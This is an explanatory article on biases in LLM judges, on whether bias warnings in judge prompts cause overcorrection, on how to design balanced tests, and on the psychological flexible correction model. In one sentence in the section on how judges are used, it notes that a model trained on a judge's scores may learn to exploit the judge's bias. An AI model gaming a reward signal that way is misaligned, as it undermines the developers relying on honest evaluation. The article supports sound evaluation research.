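# Why telling an AI evaluator about its bias can make it overcorrect

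## AI evaluators, their biases and the practice of warning them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Since about 2023, developers have used LLMs to grade writing as well as to produce it. An LLM judge, or AI evaluator, is an LLM prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. Many of these judges are biased towards answers that are long, neatly formatted or presented first. One simple remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt naming the bias and asking the judge to avoid it. Psychologists have studied the same remedy in people and found that it can cause overcorrection, in which someone who hears that a judgment may be biased adjusts so far that they end up biased the other way. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether LLM judges do something similar, and the evidence is mixed.

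### How an LLM judge works

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM-as-a-judge broadly, as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by rules, criteria or preferences. In the usual, narrower case, the prompt contains instructions, a question, and one or more answers written by other models. The judge responds in text, often with a short explanation before its verdict, and a script then extracts the verdict.

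Most judges work in one of two formats. In scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a number, perhaps from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. In pairwise choice, it sees two answers to the same question, usually labeled A and B, and names the better one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* that when a judge scores without a reference answer, it has little to anchor its number and the context can easily sway it. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with human evaluators more closely when they compare answers than when they score them.

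Pairwise prompts differ in whether they allow a tie. Some force a choice between A and B, some add a third option for answers of equal quality, and a few distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. This affects what a test can show, because a judge with no tie option has to pick one of two equally good answers, and even a faint preference for length or position can decide which.

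Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use judges' verdicts to compare models. Developers also use them in training, where a judge's scores can serve as the reward that another model learns to maximise. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that the model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's bias instead of improving its answers. For example, a judge that favours long answers will train the model to write them. Judges also label training data for new models, which *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) identifies as another way for bias to spread. Some judges assess people and their work. Gu and colleagues mention academic peer review, where submissions have grown sharply, and employers use language models to screen job applicants.

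### Five biases

A surface cue is a feature of an answer or its presentation that should not by itself decide the verdict, such as length, order, formatting or the presence of a citation. Zhou and colleagues use this idea to separate bias from plain error. A judge is biased when its verdict changes systematically with a surface cue while the quality of the answers stays fixed, whereas a judge that picks a wrong sum because it cannot do the arithmetic has made an error.

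Researchers have documented a dozen or more such biases, and five are most relevant to the evidence on warnings. The formatting and authority examples below come from test items that Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built for *The Judge Can Debias Itself*.

| Bias | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favours an answer for its place in the prompt | The judge picks the first answer, and after the two answers swap places it picks the first one again |
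| Length | Favours an answer for being longer | A correct solution gains sentences that only repeat its own steps, and starts to win |
| Formatting | Favours an answer for its layout | A wrong total of 290 fruits, with step headings and a boxed result, beats a correct 490 in plain text |
| Authority | Favours an answer for its citations or scholarly tone | An invented paper by "Sokolov et al." wins support for the claim that overcharging kills phones |
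| Self-preference | Favours an answer that the same model wrote | A judge running on Claude Opus ranks Claude Opus's answer above an equally good one from GPT |

Family bias is similar to self-preference, but the evaluator favors answers from models in its own family. Claude Opus, for example, might prefer an answer from Claude Sonnet to one from GPT. Both biases are harder to measure than the others. To test for length bias, a researcher can pad an answer without changing its substance, but two models rarely write answers that differ only in authorship.

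The table describes each bias in its usual direction, but a given judge may be biased the other way. It could mark answers down for being long, or for including a citation that it ought to ignore. A measure of bias therefore needs to detect bias in either direction.

### Signed bias

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, uses a measure that does. The test consists of pairs of answers that deserve a tie, where one answer carries the cue and the other does not. The signed bias *b* is then

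*b* = P(prefers the answer with the cue) − P(prefers the other answer).

Signed bias runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs, picks the longer answer in 30, picks the shorter in 8 and calls the other 12 a tie. Its signed length bias is 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44. A negative value means the judge avoids the cue. For position bias, the cue is the first slot, so a positive value means the judge prefers whichever answer comes first.

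The measure shows which way a judge leans and by how much, but it does not measure whether the judge can tell good answers from bad. A judge that correctly declares a tie every time scores zero, and so does one that picks the longer answer half the time and the shorter answer the other half.

### How biased are the judges?

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested five AI judges for position, length and formatting bias, using 50 pairs for each and a minimal prompt that allowed ties. The position test put the same text in both slots. The length test paired an answer of about 64 words with an expansion of about 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts. The formatting test paired a markdown version (with markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) with a plain prose version of the same content, and ran each pair in both orders.

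Position bias was at most 0.04 in every judge. The other two were another matter:

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

According to one summary line in the paper, length bias is negative in all models, but the results table contradicts this. The table is more reliable because it is based on a count of which answer was longer.

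A preference for markdown may not be a bias, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two human annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. But the gap between the annotators and the Gemini models is wide enough that a larger panel would be unlikely to close it.

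The length figures deserve more caution than they usually get, at least at the lower end. With 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer. Chance could easily produce that margin unless nearly all the remaining pairs were ties. In Soumik's comparison of remedies, asking the same judge to reason step by step was enough to move the figure to +0.06. Llama's +0.44 is a margin of 22 verdicts. The table therefore firmly supports the claim that judges differ in how much they favour length, but it is only weak evidence that some favour shorter answers.

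An average can also hide opposite biases within one judge. GPT-4o's average formatting bias was only +0.10, but it was +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. These values are rough because each topic had only ten questions, shown in two orders. Still, a developer who told GPT-4o to stop favouring markdown would be giving it advice that fits factual questions but not creative writing, where it already leaned against markdown.

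Other studies give less reassuring results on position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on real pairs of answers from MT-Bench, in both orders, and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If there were no ties, these figures would double on Soumik's scale, putting Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 0.25, far above the 0.04 ceiling in Soumik's test. The most likely explanation is that judges can easily call two identical texts a tie, whereas position can affect their choice between different answers of similar quality. Norman and colleagues report only the size of the gap, not which slot each judge favoured. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges on average favoured the first slot on all five criteria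 tested.

All five of Soumik's judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five newer ones (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) and two from the previous generation. One answer in each of their pairs was better than the other, whereas Soumik's pairs deserved a tie. They added a cue to one answer and recorded how that answer's share of the verdicts changed, so their numbers are signed like Soumik's, but on a different scale.

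The five newer judges showed much less position bias. Moving the better answer to second place lowered its share of the verdicts by 42 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22 with GPT-4o, but by no more than 6 with any of the newer judges. Padding the better answer with redundant phrases raised its share by 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 10 to 19 points with the newer judges. Fake citations also raised an answer's share with GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it with each of the newer judges, by 14 to 39 points depending on the judge and on which answer carried the citation.

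This is much stronger evidence of reversed leanings than Claude Sonnet 4's six verdicts, but it is less clear that the new leanings are mistakes. Redundant padding makes an answer a little worse, and a judge may reasonably count that against it. GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations, and some of them are implausible. Lukassen and colleagues accept that only a test with real citations could settle whether disfavoring them is bias or good judgment. The results do rule out the assumption that a modern judge must favor long answers and citations.

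### What a warning says

A warning here is a sentence in the instructions that names a bias and asks the evaluator to avoid it. Researchers also call this practice bias-aware prompting. Some warnings are now routine enough to be part of the standard prompt. Lukassen and colleagues gave every evaluator an instruction, taken from Ye and colleagues, that includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The same instruction includes similar warnings about the order of the answers and the names of the assistants.

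The newer judges marked down padded answers under a prompt that told them to disregard length. The data cannot show that the warning caused the penalty, because no judge ran without it. The newer judges also penalized citations at least as heavily, although the prompt did not mention them, so a judge can evidently penalize a feature without being warned about it.

The line about length does not assume which way the judge leans, but many warnings do. The length, position, formatting and authority warnings in Yin and colleagues' study all assume that the judge has the textbook bias. The length warning describes "the tendency to favor longer, more detailed answers over shorter ones" and adds the instruction "Do NOT penalize an answer for being short or concise", but it offers no matching protection to long answers. The position warning tells a judge that leans towards the first answer by default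 to "reconsider whether Output (b) might actually be better". The formatting and authority warnings likewise protect only the plain or uncited answer.

The assumption that a judge favors longer answers is right for Llama 3.3-70B, but GPT-4o has almost no length bias, and the assumption is backwards for a judge that already penalizes padding. Suppose, for illustration, that a length warning shifted every judge by 0.30 towards shorter answers. Llama's bias would shrink from +0.44 to +0.14, but GPT-4o's would go from −0.04 to −0.34, leaving it far more biased than before. Real warnings may not shift every judge equally, and a capable judge might adjust only where it has a bias to correct. The question is therefore how a warning affects a judge whose bias is small, absent or reversed.

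## What counts as overcorrection, and which tests can detect it

A warning can shrink a judge's bias, reverse it or make it larger, and a little algebra keeps these outcomes apart. Imagine a judge that compares two answers, A and B. Its preference for A is

preference = *q* + *bx* − *cx*.

Here *q* is the true quality gap, positive when A is better. The cue difference *x* is 1 if only A has the surface cue, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they match. The judge's bias towards the cue is *b*, and its correction in response to a warning is *c*. The judge picks A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. The units are arbitrary and the values below are illustrative.

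When the answers are equally good, *q* is zero and only the cue can affect the verdict. The cue's net effect is *b* − *c*, the bias that remains after the correction.

| Outcome | Bias *b* | Correction *c* | Remaining bias *b* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | +0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Exact correction | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | +0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Misdirected correction (no bias at the start) | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
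| Misdirected correction (bias already reversed) | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.42 |

A judge with a positive bias undercorrects if *c* is between zero and *b*, and overcorrects if *c* is larger than *b*. If the judge had no bias, or already leaned away from the cue, any push against the cue is misdirected because it moves the judge's bias further from zero.

Suppose the overcorrecting judge in the table used to favour answers with citations and now marks them down. Its bias is still half as large as before, at −0.20 instead of +0.40. Overcorrection makes a judge more biased only when the correction is more than twice the original bias. For example, if *c* were 0.90, the remaining bias would be −0.50. A study can therefore show that a warning caused overcorrection without showing that it made the judge more biased.

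A misdirected correction makes the existing bias larger. In the last row, a hypothetical correction of 0.30 more than triples the length bias that Soumik measured in Claude Sonnet 4, from −0.12 to −0.42. According to the flexible correction model, a psychological account of how people correct their judgments, people can overcorrect or correct in the wrong direction because they adjust for the bias they believe they have.

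A remaining bias of −0.20 makes a cited answer lose when it is better by only 0.10, but not when it is better by 0.30. Cues in general mainly affect close verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in eight specialised judge models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. Across all but two of their tests combined, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

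### Resolution loss, harshness and noise

A warning can change a judge's verdicts without causing overcorrection. It may instead cause resolution loss, which means the judge becomes less able to tell a better answer from a worse one. In the formula, the judge gives less weight to *q* or needs a larger total before it names a winner, which usually shows up as too many ties.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) has the clearest example of overcorrection. It tested judges under increasingly strict debiasing prompts, on pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion. The plain answer fully supported that conclusion, while the cited answer omitted or weakened a necessary step. Human annotators called only 9% of such pairs ties. Under the second-strictest prompt, Claude picked the better, plain answer in 71.5% of cases and declared a tie in 28.5%. Under the strictest, Claude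 and DeepSeek picked the better answer in only 11% to 15% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 2%. The cited answer almost never won, so nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

These judges had stopped naming winners, which is different from overcorrecting. A judge that overcorrects for citations favors plain answers. The plain answer was the right one here, so the formula predicts that overcorrection would have raised its share of the verdicts, but that share fell sharply.

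A tie can be the correct verdict. The same work included pairs of nearly equal quality, which humans judged to be ties 96% of the time and the commercial judges 96% to 100% of the time. A rise in ties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the quality gaps were.

General harshness differs from overcorrection because the judge lowers every score by about the same amount. Suppose a judge gives a cited answer 8 and a plain answer 7 before a warning, then 6 and 5 after it. A pairwise comparison would not detect the change, because the cited answer still leads by one point. In a scoring test, a researcher who rescored only the cited answers would see a two-point drop and might conclude that the warning had cured a citation bias. Rescoring the plain answers too would show that they dropped by the same amount.

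*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) shows how to measure harshness and resolution separately. It had 16 vision-language models rate how badly videos violated the laws of physics. It measured harshness as the average severity of the errors a model reported, and resolution as the gap between the model's ratings of the worst and best videos. All 16 models, harsh or lenient, rated implausible videos as worse than faithful ones. But models that reported little error overall also had smaller gaps, so the two measures were not independent. A large enough shift in harshness could therefore crowd the scores at one end of the scale and cause some loss of resolution.

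The most ordinary alternative is random noise, since many judges give different verdicts when they see the same prompt twice. To account for this, Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added a cue. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 10% of its verdicts when they replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of well-known models, but it also changed 9% when they repeated the same prompt.

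Small samples also add noise, which can hide overcorrection. Suppose a judge must choose between two equally good answers and picks the one with the cue 40% of the time, a signed bias of −0.20. A test with 50 pairs would detect that bias at the 5% significance level only about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require nearly 200 pairs. A test the size of Soumik's would therefore miss many overcorrections of a plausible size.

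### When the cue partly tracks quality

So far quality and the cue have been separate, but they often overlap. One answer may be longer than another because it explains more. Suppose the extra length is worth 0.30 to the reader and the judge gives it 0.40. The judge's bias is only 0.10. A warning that removed the whole 0.40 would also be overcorrection, because the judge would look neutral about length but undervalue the longer answer by 0.30.

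Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's comparisons alone cannot show how much of its preference for length reflects quality and how much is bias. Their model is close to the formula above, with a curve that turns preference into the probability of a verdict. If you add any amount to the value that length contributes to quality and subtract the same amount from the judge's bias, every predicted verdict stays the same, so more data does not help. They increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and learned nothing more about the split between quality and bias.

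Correcting for length using only the judge's verdicts assumes that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues show what happens when this assumption holds and when it fails. On one set of pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes bad answers built to look attractive, a statistical correction for length and format raised agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and a correction for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%. The two results are not quite comparable, because human verdicts guided only the first correction. But the harm on SummEval is what we would expect when length and quality are related, and a warning in a prompt carries the same risk.

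Tests can separate a preference for wording from a preference for quality by varying the cue while holding the content fixed. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in a terse and a wordy version, so any preference between them can only come from the wording. Soumik supplemented the padded pairs with 25 pairs that set a full answer against a version cut to roughly 40% of its length. The longer answer is the better one in these pairs, and all five judges chose it between 88% and 100% of the time without a warning. A judge that had learned to distrust length itself would start choosing the shortened answers.

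### Self-preference, where quality and cue are hardest to separate

With self-preference, the cue is authorship, but a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, whose answers can be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. To see whether a preference was justified, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

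Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a mathematics problem in these pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time. The figure for a Llama model of similar size was 95%. On the other two tasks, the figures for these models ranged from 81% to 89%.

When Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer to a mathematics problem and its rival had the right one, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Its preference for its own answers can still be justified in most cases, because a strong model is rarely wrong where a weaker one is right. For example, if each of 100 pairs had one correct answer and the judge's own was correct in 96, a judge that always picked itself without reading either answer would have a justified preference in 96% of cases. That high figure mostly reflects how good the model is at mathematics, and only the other four pairs test its fairness.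 A warning that made this judge choose at random would correct about two of its four wrong verdicts and make about 48 of its 96 right ones wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that even the undeserved wins are all due to self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong finds that problem hard, so as a judge it may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. As a control, they replace the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and they count only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

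Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers in mathematics with an average probability of 54%, of which 20 percentage points remained after the control. On multiple-choice questions, 19 of 62 points remained. The bias in this model looks real but about a third as large as it first seemed, and the mathematics result is based on just 20 examples.

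Some judges were biased against their own output. GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to favour its own inferior news summary than another model's inferior summary, so warning it against self-preference on that task would be misdirected. This result is less certain than the mathematics results because another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

The effect of an authorship label is easier to study than the effect of authorship itself, because a researcher can change the label without changing the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the label and the true source separately, using texts of matched quality. The label shifted the judges' ratings on every dimension tested, while the true source had no significant effect. A test of whether judges overcorrect for self-preference should therefore also vary the two separately,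 since a warning might change how judges respond to one but not the other.

### Why a one-sided test cannot detect overcorrection

Many tests of warnings always put the cue on the wrong answer. In such a one-sided test, the judge's preference for the right answer is *q* − *b* + *c*, where *q* is its preference without the cue, *b* is its bias toward the cue, and *c* is its correction. This preference grows with *c*, so even an excessive correction scores well. When the cue is on the right answer, the preference is *q* + *b* − *c*, and a larger correction counts against the judge. A balanced test contains equal numbers of both kinds of case.

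| Judge | Accuracy, cue on the wrong answer | Accuracy, cue on the right answer | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects the cue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the cue | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores the cue and judges perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge that crosses out whichever answer has a citation, without reading a word of either, gets full marks on the one-sided test.

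Yin and colleagues put their fabricated citations, confident phrasing and professional formatting on the incorrect answer in every item, so higher accuracy after a warning could mean either that the judge became fairer or that it now rejects any answer with citations. They do consider overcorrection for another remedy, in which the judge reviews its own verdict for bias, but dismiss it because the review did not turn correct verdicts on the citation items into incorrect ones. But if the cited answer is always wrong, rejecting it for its citations cannot produce an incorrect verdict.

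Lukassen and colleagues show the problem by adding fake citations to either the better or the worse answer. Without a citation, the median judge of the newer generation was right 67% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 89% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. A test that added citations only to the worse answer would have reported a 22-point gain in accuracy. Nobody had warned these judges about citations, but an overcorrecting judge would produce the same pattern.

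A one-sided test that pads only the worse answer can also find almost no effect when the judge is already accurate, because its score has little room to rise. The median newer judge picked the better answer 97% of the time without padding. Padding the worse answer raised its accuracy to 98%, while padding the better answer cut it to 85%.

Averaging accuracy across cases where the citation is on the worse answer and cases where it is on the better one can hide a bias. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 59% of the time without a citation, 94% with one on the worse answer and 27% with one on the better. The last two figures average about 60%, almost the same as without citations, even though the citations decided a large share of the verdicts. The difference between the two figures is a better summary. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this method for length, subtracting accuracy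 when the shorter answer is correct from accuracy when the longer one is. The same subtraction for GPT-6.1 Sol and citations gives 27 − 94, or −67 points, and the minus sign means the bias was against the cited answer.

Lopsided tests can also make judges with an ordinary, uncorrected bias look more accurate than they are. The vision-language judges in that work tended to favour the more informative answer even when it misdescribed the image. In the original data, this preference pointed to the wrong answer in only 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When it pointed to the wrong answer in half the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing.

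### What a sufficient test contains

A test that can detect overcorrection, and tell it from the alternatives, needs five ingredients:

- Equal pairs, in which the answers have the same content and only one carries the cue. If the signed bias is positive without the warning and negative with it, the judge has overcorrected. Human annotators should confirm that the pairs deserve a tie.
- Pairs with the cue on the wrong answer. These show whether the warning does its intended job of stopping the cue from winning undeserved verdicts.
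- Pairs with the cue on the right answer, and quality gaps that match those in the other half. Even an exact correction may cost some accuracy here, because the old bias was helping the right answer. The sign of overcorrection is that accuracy falls below its level in the pairs with the cue on the wrong answer.
- Moderate quality gaps. If one answer is far better, a remaining bias of −0.20 will rarely change the verdict, and if the gap is tiny, a tie may be the fair result. In between, a reversed bias costs verdicts on one side, while resolution loss turns correct verdicts into ties on both.
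- An unwarned baseline, with the same judge and the same pairs. A warned judge with a signed bias of −0.20 may have overcorrected from +0.40, or it may have been at −0.20 all along. Running the baseline twice also shows how many verdicts change by chance.

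## The flexible correction model: adjusting by a belief about one's bias

A judge with a bias *b* who corrects by *c* is left with a bias of *b* − *c*. The flexible correction model, which the social psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener proposed in the 1990s, is an account of what determines *c* when the judge is a person. People cannot observe the bias in their own judgments, so they adjust by the bias they believe they have.

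Let *e* be a person's estimate of their own bias. If they correct fully for it, *c* equals *e* and the remaining bias is *b* − *e*, which is zero only if the estimate is right. Overestimating a bias therefore leads to overcorrection, and believing in a nonexistent bias leads to misdirected correction. Setting *c* equal to *e* is a slight simplification, since a tired or half-hearted person may correct for only part of the bias they believe they have.

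### From suspicion to adjustment

In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) list four conditions for correcting a judgment. A person must be willing and able to look for bias, find a possible source of it, have a theory about how far and in which direction that source distorts the judgment, and be willing and able to adjust the judgment according to that theory.

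Suppose a teacher is marking an essay by a pupil she likes. She suspects that her liking has raised the grade, guesses that it added half a grade, and takes half a grade off. Her guess is a naive theory, meaning an everyday belief rather than a scientific one. She may have held it for years or made it up on the spot. The pupil now gets the right mark if her liking really added half a grade, but a mark that is half a grade too low if it added nothing.

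The process can fail at any of these points. A teacher who never suspects she is biased leaves the whole bias in place. So does one who thinks a pleasant pupil deserves a better grade, because people correct only for influences they regard as illegitimate or unwanted, as Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000) explain in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*. A conscientious teacher with a wrong theory of her bias may still make the grade less accurate. People don't have to deliberately calculate a correction. Petty and colleagues expect corrections to become more automatic with practice, and they do not assume that people can report how they made one.

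People who badly want to be accurate often don't go through these steps unprompted, because thinking hard about a question is different from looking for bias in one's own thinking. In an earlier experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in either a pleasant or a neutral mood. Only some of them had a personal reason to think about the product. A pleasant mood improved attitudes to the product in both groups. It did so without changing the thoughts of students who had little reason to think, but among those who were thinking hard, it led to more favourable thoughts, which led to more favourable attitudes. Thinking harder did not remove the bias because the mood had biased the students' reasons for liking the product, and those reasons would have looked good to them.

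Careful thought sometimes weakens an irrelevant influence. In older persuasion experiments, a likable speaker lost their advantage when the topic mattered personally to the audience or when people had to justify their judgments. People may have corrected for liking the speaker, the arguments may have outweighed that liking, or people may have treated the speaker's charm as another argument and judged it weak. Of these, only correction involves a theory of bias and can therefore go wrong in the way the model describes.

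### Correcting towards the context

Much of the early research on correction was about context, meaning whatever a person saw or thought about just before making a judgment. A judgment shows assimilation when it moves towards the context, as when reading the word "helpful" makes a stranger seem more helpful. It shows contrast when it moves away, as when a week in Hawaii makes the weather at home seem worse.

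Many psychologists had assumed that assimilation comes naturally and that contrast results from an effort to correct for it, so correcting would always move a judgment away from the context. Petty and Wegener (1993), in an earlier article also called *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this assumption in four experiments. Experiment 1 showed that people expect assimilation for some pairings of context and target, and contrast for others.

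In Experiment 2, Petty and Wegener chose a context that people expected to cause contrast, and it did so when people had no instruction to correct. When the researchers asked people to correct for the context, their judgments moved towards it, the opposite of what the older view predicts. Experiment 3 ruled out the possibility that people had merely changed how they used the words on the rating scale. In Experiment 4, subtler cues produced the same corrections as the explicit instruction.

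An instruction to correct for bias can change people's judgments without saying which way the bias runs. In a task from this line of research, described in Vaughn and Weary's (2003) *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, people thought about tropical holiday spots and then rated the weather in Midwestern places. The instruction did not say which way the holiday spots might bias them, but their ratings of the Midwest still went up, as expected if they believed that thinking about the tropics had lowered those ratings. Vaughn and Weary confirmed that people hold this belief by asking 29 students how being in a dream holiday spot would affect their view of an ordinary place. The average answer was −2.34 on a scale from −4 (much less pleasant) to +4 (much more pleasant).

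Wegener and Petty followed this up in 1995 with a more demanding test, comparing people who held opposite theories about the same context. People who thought the context had drawn their judgment towards it adjusted away from it, while people who thought it had pushed their judgment away adjusted towards it. According to Petty and colleagues, the theories predicted the size of the corrections as well as their direction, and some corrections created a bias where none had existed.

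Unpublished data from 1996, which Petty and colleagues summarise, fit the same pattern. In what seemed to be a separate study, students first stated how they thought noise affects people's reactions to a speaker. Later in the session, they listened to a persuasive message through static and were then told to correct for bias. The more a student believed that noise makes people react badly, the more favourably that student rated the speaker and the message. Since every student was told to correct, those who gave higher ratings may have done so even without the instruction. Noise is still a useful case because no one has a rule that static makes an argument true or false, so students probably had to work out a theory of its effect on the spot.

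### Likable and dislikable speakers

In their 1998 experiments, Petty and colleagues tested whether correction could reverse the usual advantage of a likable speaker. In Study 1, 120 undergraduates at Ohio State University read a speech proposing that students pass a set of comprehensive exams before they graduate. Before the speech, they read an interview with the speaker, who had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan. In it, he either praised Ohio State's students above Michigan's or criticized Ohio State's students. Half the participants read strong arguments for the exams, for example that graduates of universities with such exams earned over $4,000 more in their first job. The others read weak ones, for example that the exams motivate students by making them anxious.

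Just before giving their opinions, half the students were told not to let "non-speech factors, such as your personal opinion about the speaker" influence their ratings. The table shows how much the students favoured the exams, on a standardised scale where zero is the average.

| Study 1 | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | +0.18 | −0.35 | +0.53 |
| Instruction to correct | −0.07 | +0.23 | −0.30 |

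The instruction clearly changed the effect of likability (*p* < 0.01), but it is less clear that it reversed the effect. The original gap of 0.53 was not significant at the usual 5% level, so a gap of 0.30 in the other direction, between groups of about the same size, could easily be chance. Petty and colleagues write that the effect disappeared and "was slightly reversed".

The instruction, however, barely changed the effect of the arguments. Students who read strong arguments averaged +0.29 and those who read weak ones −0.29. If the instruction had worked by making students think harder about the speech, it should have widened this difference. That supports the idea that correcting is separate from thinking carefully, although the students had already finished reading when they received the instruction.

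Study 2 tested what happens when people correct for a bias that careful reading has already removed. All 56 students, about seven in each of eight conditions, read the strong arguments. Half read that the exams might start in ten years, and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. The other half read that the exams might start next year, when they would have to take them, and had to keep only one digit in mind. Petty and colleagues expected this second half to read more attentively and so be less swayed by the speaker. Attitudes could range from −16 to +16.

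| Study 2 | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers, no instruction | 12.14 | 6.00 | +6.14 |
| Attentive readers, no instruction | 9.00 | 8.43 | +0.57 |
| All readers, no instruction | 10.57 | 7.21 | +3.36 |
| All readers, instruction to correct | 9.29 | 11.64 | −2.35 |

Petty and colleagues conclude that the attentive readers corrected for a bias they did not have, and that this made the dislikable speaker more persuasive than the likable one. The evidence for this reversal in Study 2 is indirect, although people often cite the study for it. They plotted the reversal among attentive readers but did not test it separately. The instruction changed the effect of likability across all 56 students (*p* < 0.02), and the change did not differ detectably between attentive and distracted readers (*p* > 0.6).

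A rough calculation suggests how strong it might be. The instruction shifted the overall gap by 5.71 points, from +3.36 to −2.35. If the shift was the same for distracted and attentive readers, the gap fell from +6.14 to about +0.4 among distracted readers and from +0.57 to about −5.1 among attentive readers. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for a gap between two groups of seven, so a gap of −5.1 would be just large enough to pass a conventional significance test. But this assumes an equal shift for distracted and attentive readers, and the study is far too small to confirm that.

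The same standard error applies to the attentive readers' starting point. Their gap of +0.57 is consistent with no bias, but also with a true bias from about −4 to +5. The evidence that they were less swayed than distracted readers was also weak (*p* < 0.09). So Study 2 is better evidence that correction reversed the effect of likability than that there was nothing to correct. The attentive readers overcorrected if they began with a small bias towards the likable speaker, but if they began with none, they corrected for a bias they didn't have.

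Another complication is that Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team at American football midway through the study. The speaker had ties to Michigan, so Petty and colleagues excluded the sessions held after the game. They disclosed this and analysed those sessions separately. The instruction had no effect on the excluded students, who also reported making much less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before the game). This fits the model, since people who think their dislike is justified have no reason to correct for it. But Petty and colleagues offered that explanation after seeing the data, and only the sessions they kept support their prediction.

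### What the rival models predict

Three other accounts cover the same phenomena: Leonard Martin's set-reset model, the inclusion-exclusion model from Schwarz and Bless's (1991) *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, and Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's account of mental contamination. They differ in how they describe what a person does when correcting.

| Account | How a person corrects | Direction of the correction |
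|---|---|---|
| Set-reset | Discards reactions that seem to come from the context | Away from the context |
| Inclusion-exclusion | Leaves the context out of their picture of the target | Usually away from the context |
| Mental contamination | Adjusts by a belief about the bias, if they notice it at all | Depends on the belief |
| Flexible correction | Adjusts by a naive theory of the bias | Depends on the theory |

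In Martin's model, people who realise that an earlier task has put an idea into their head try to keep it out of their judgment and interpret the target through a different idea. They may overcorrect because part of their genuine reaction to the target resembles their reaction to the context, and they discard both. Correcting this way takes effort. In three experiments by Martin and colleagues, people who were aware of the earlier task showed contrast if they were motivated and undistracted, and assimilation if they were not. Schwarz and Bless object that these experiments compared positive contexts with negative ones and had no group without a context, so the experiments cannot show whether people went past the judgment they would have made without one.

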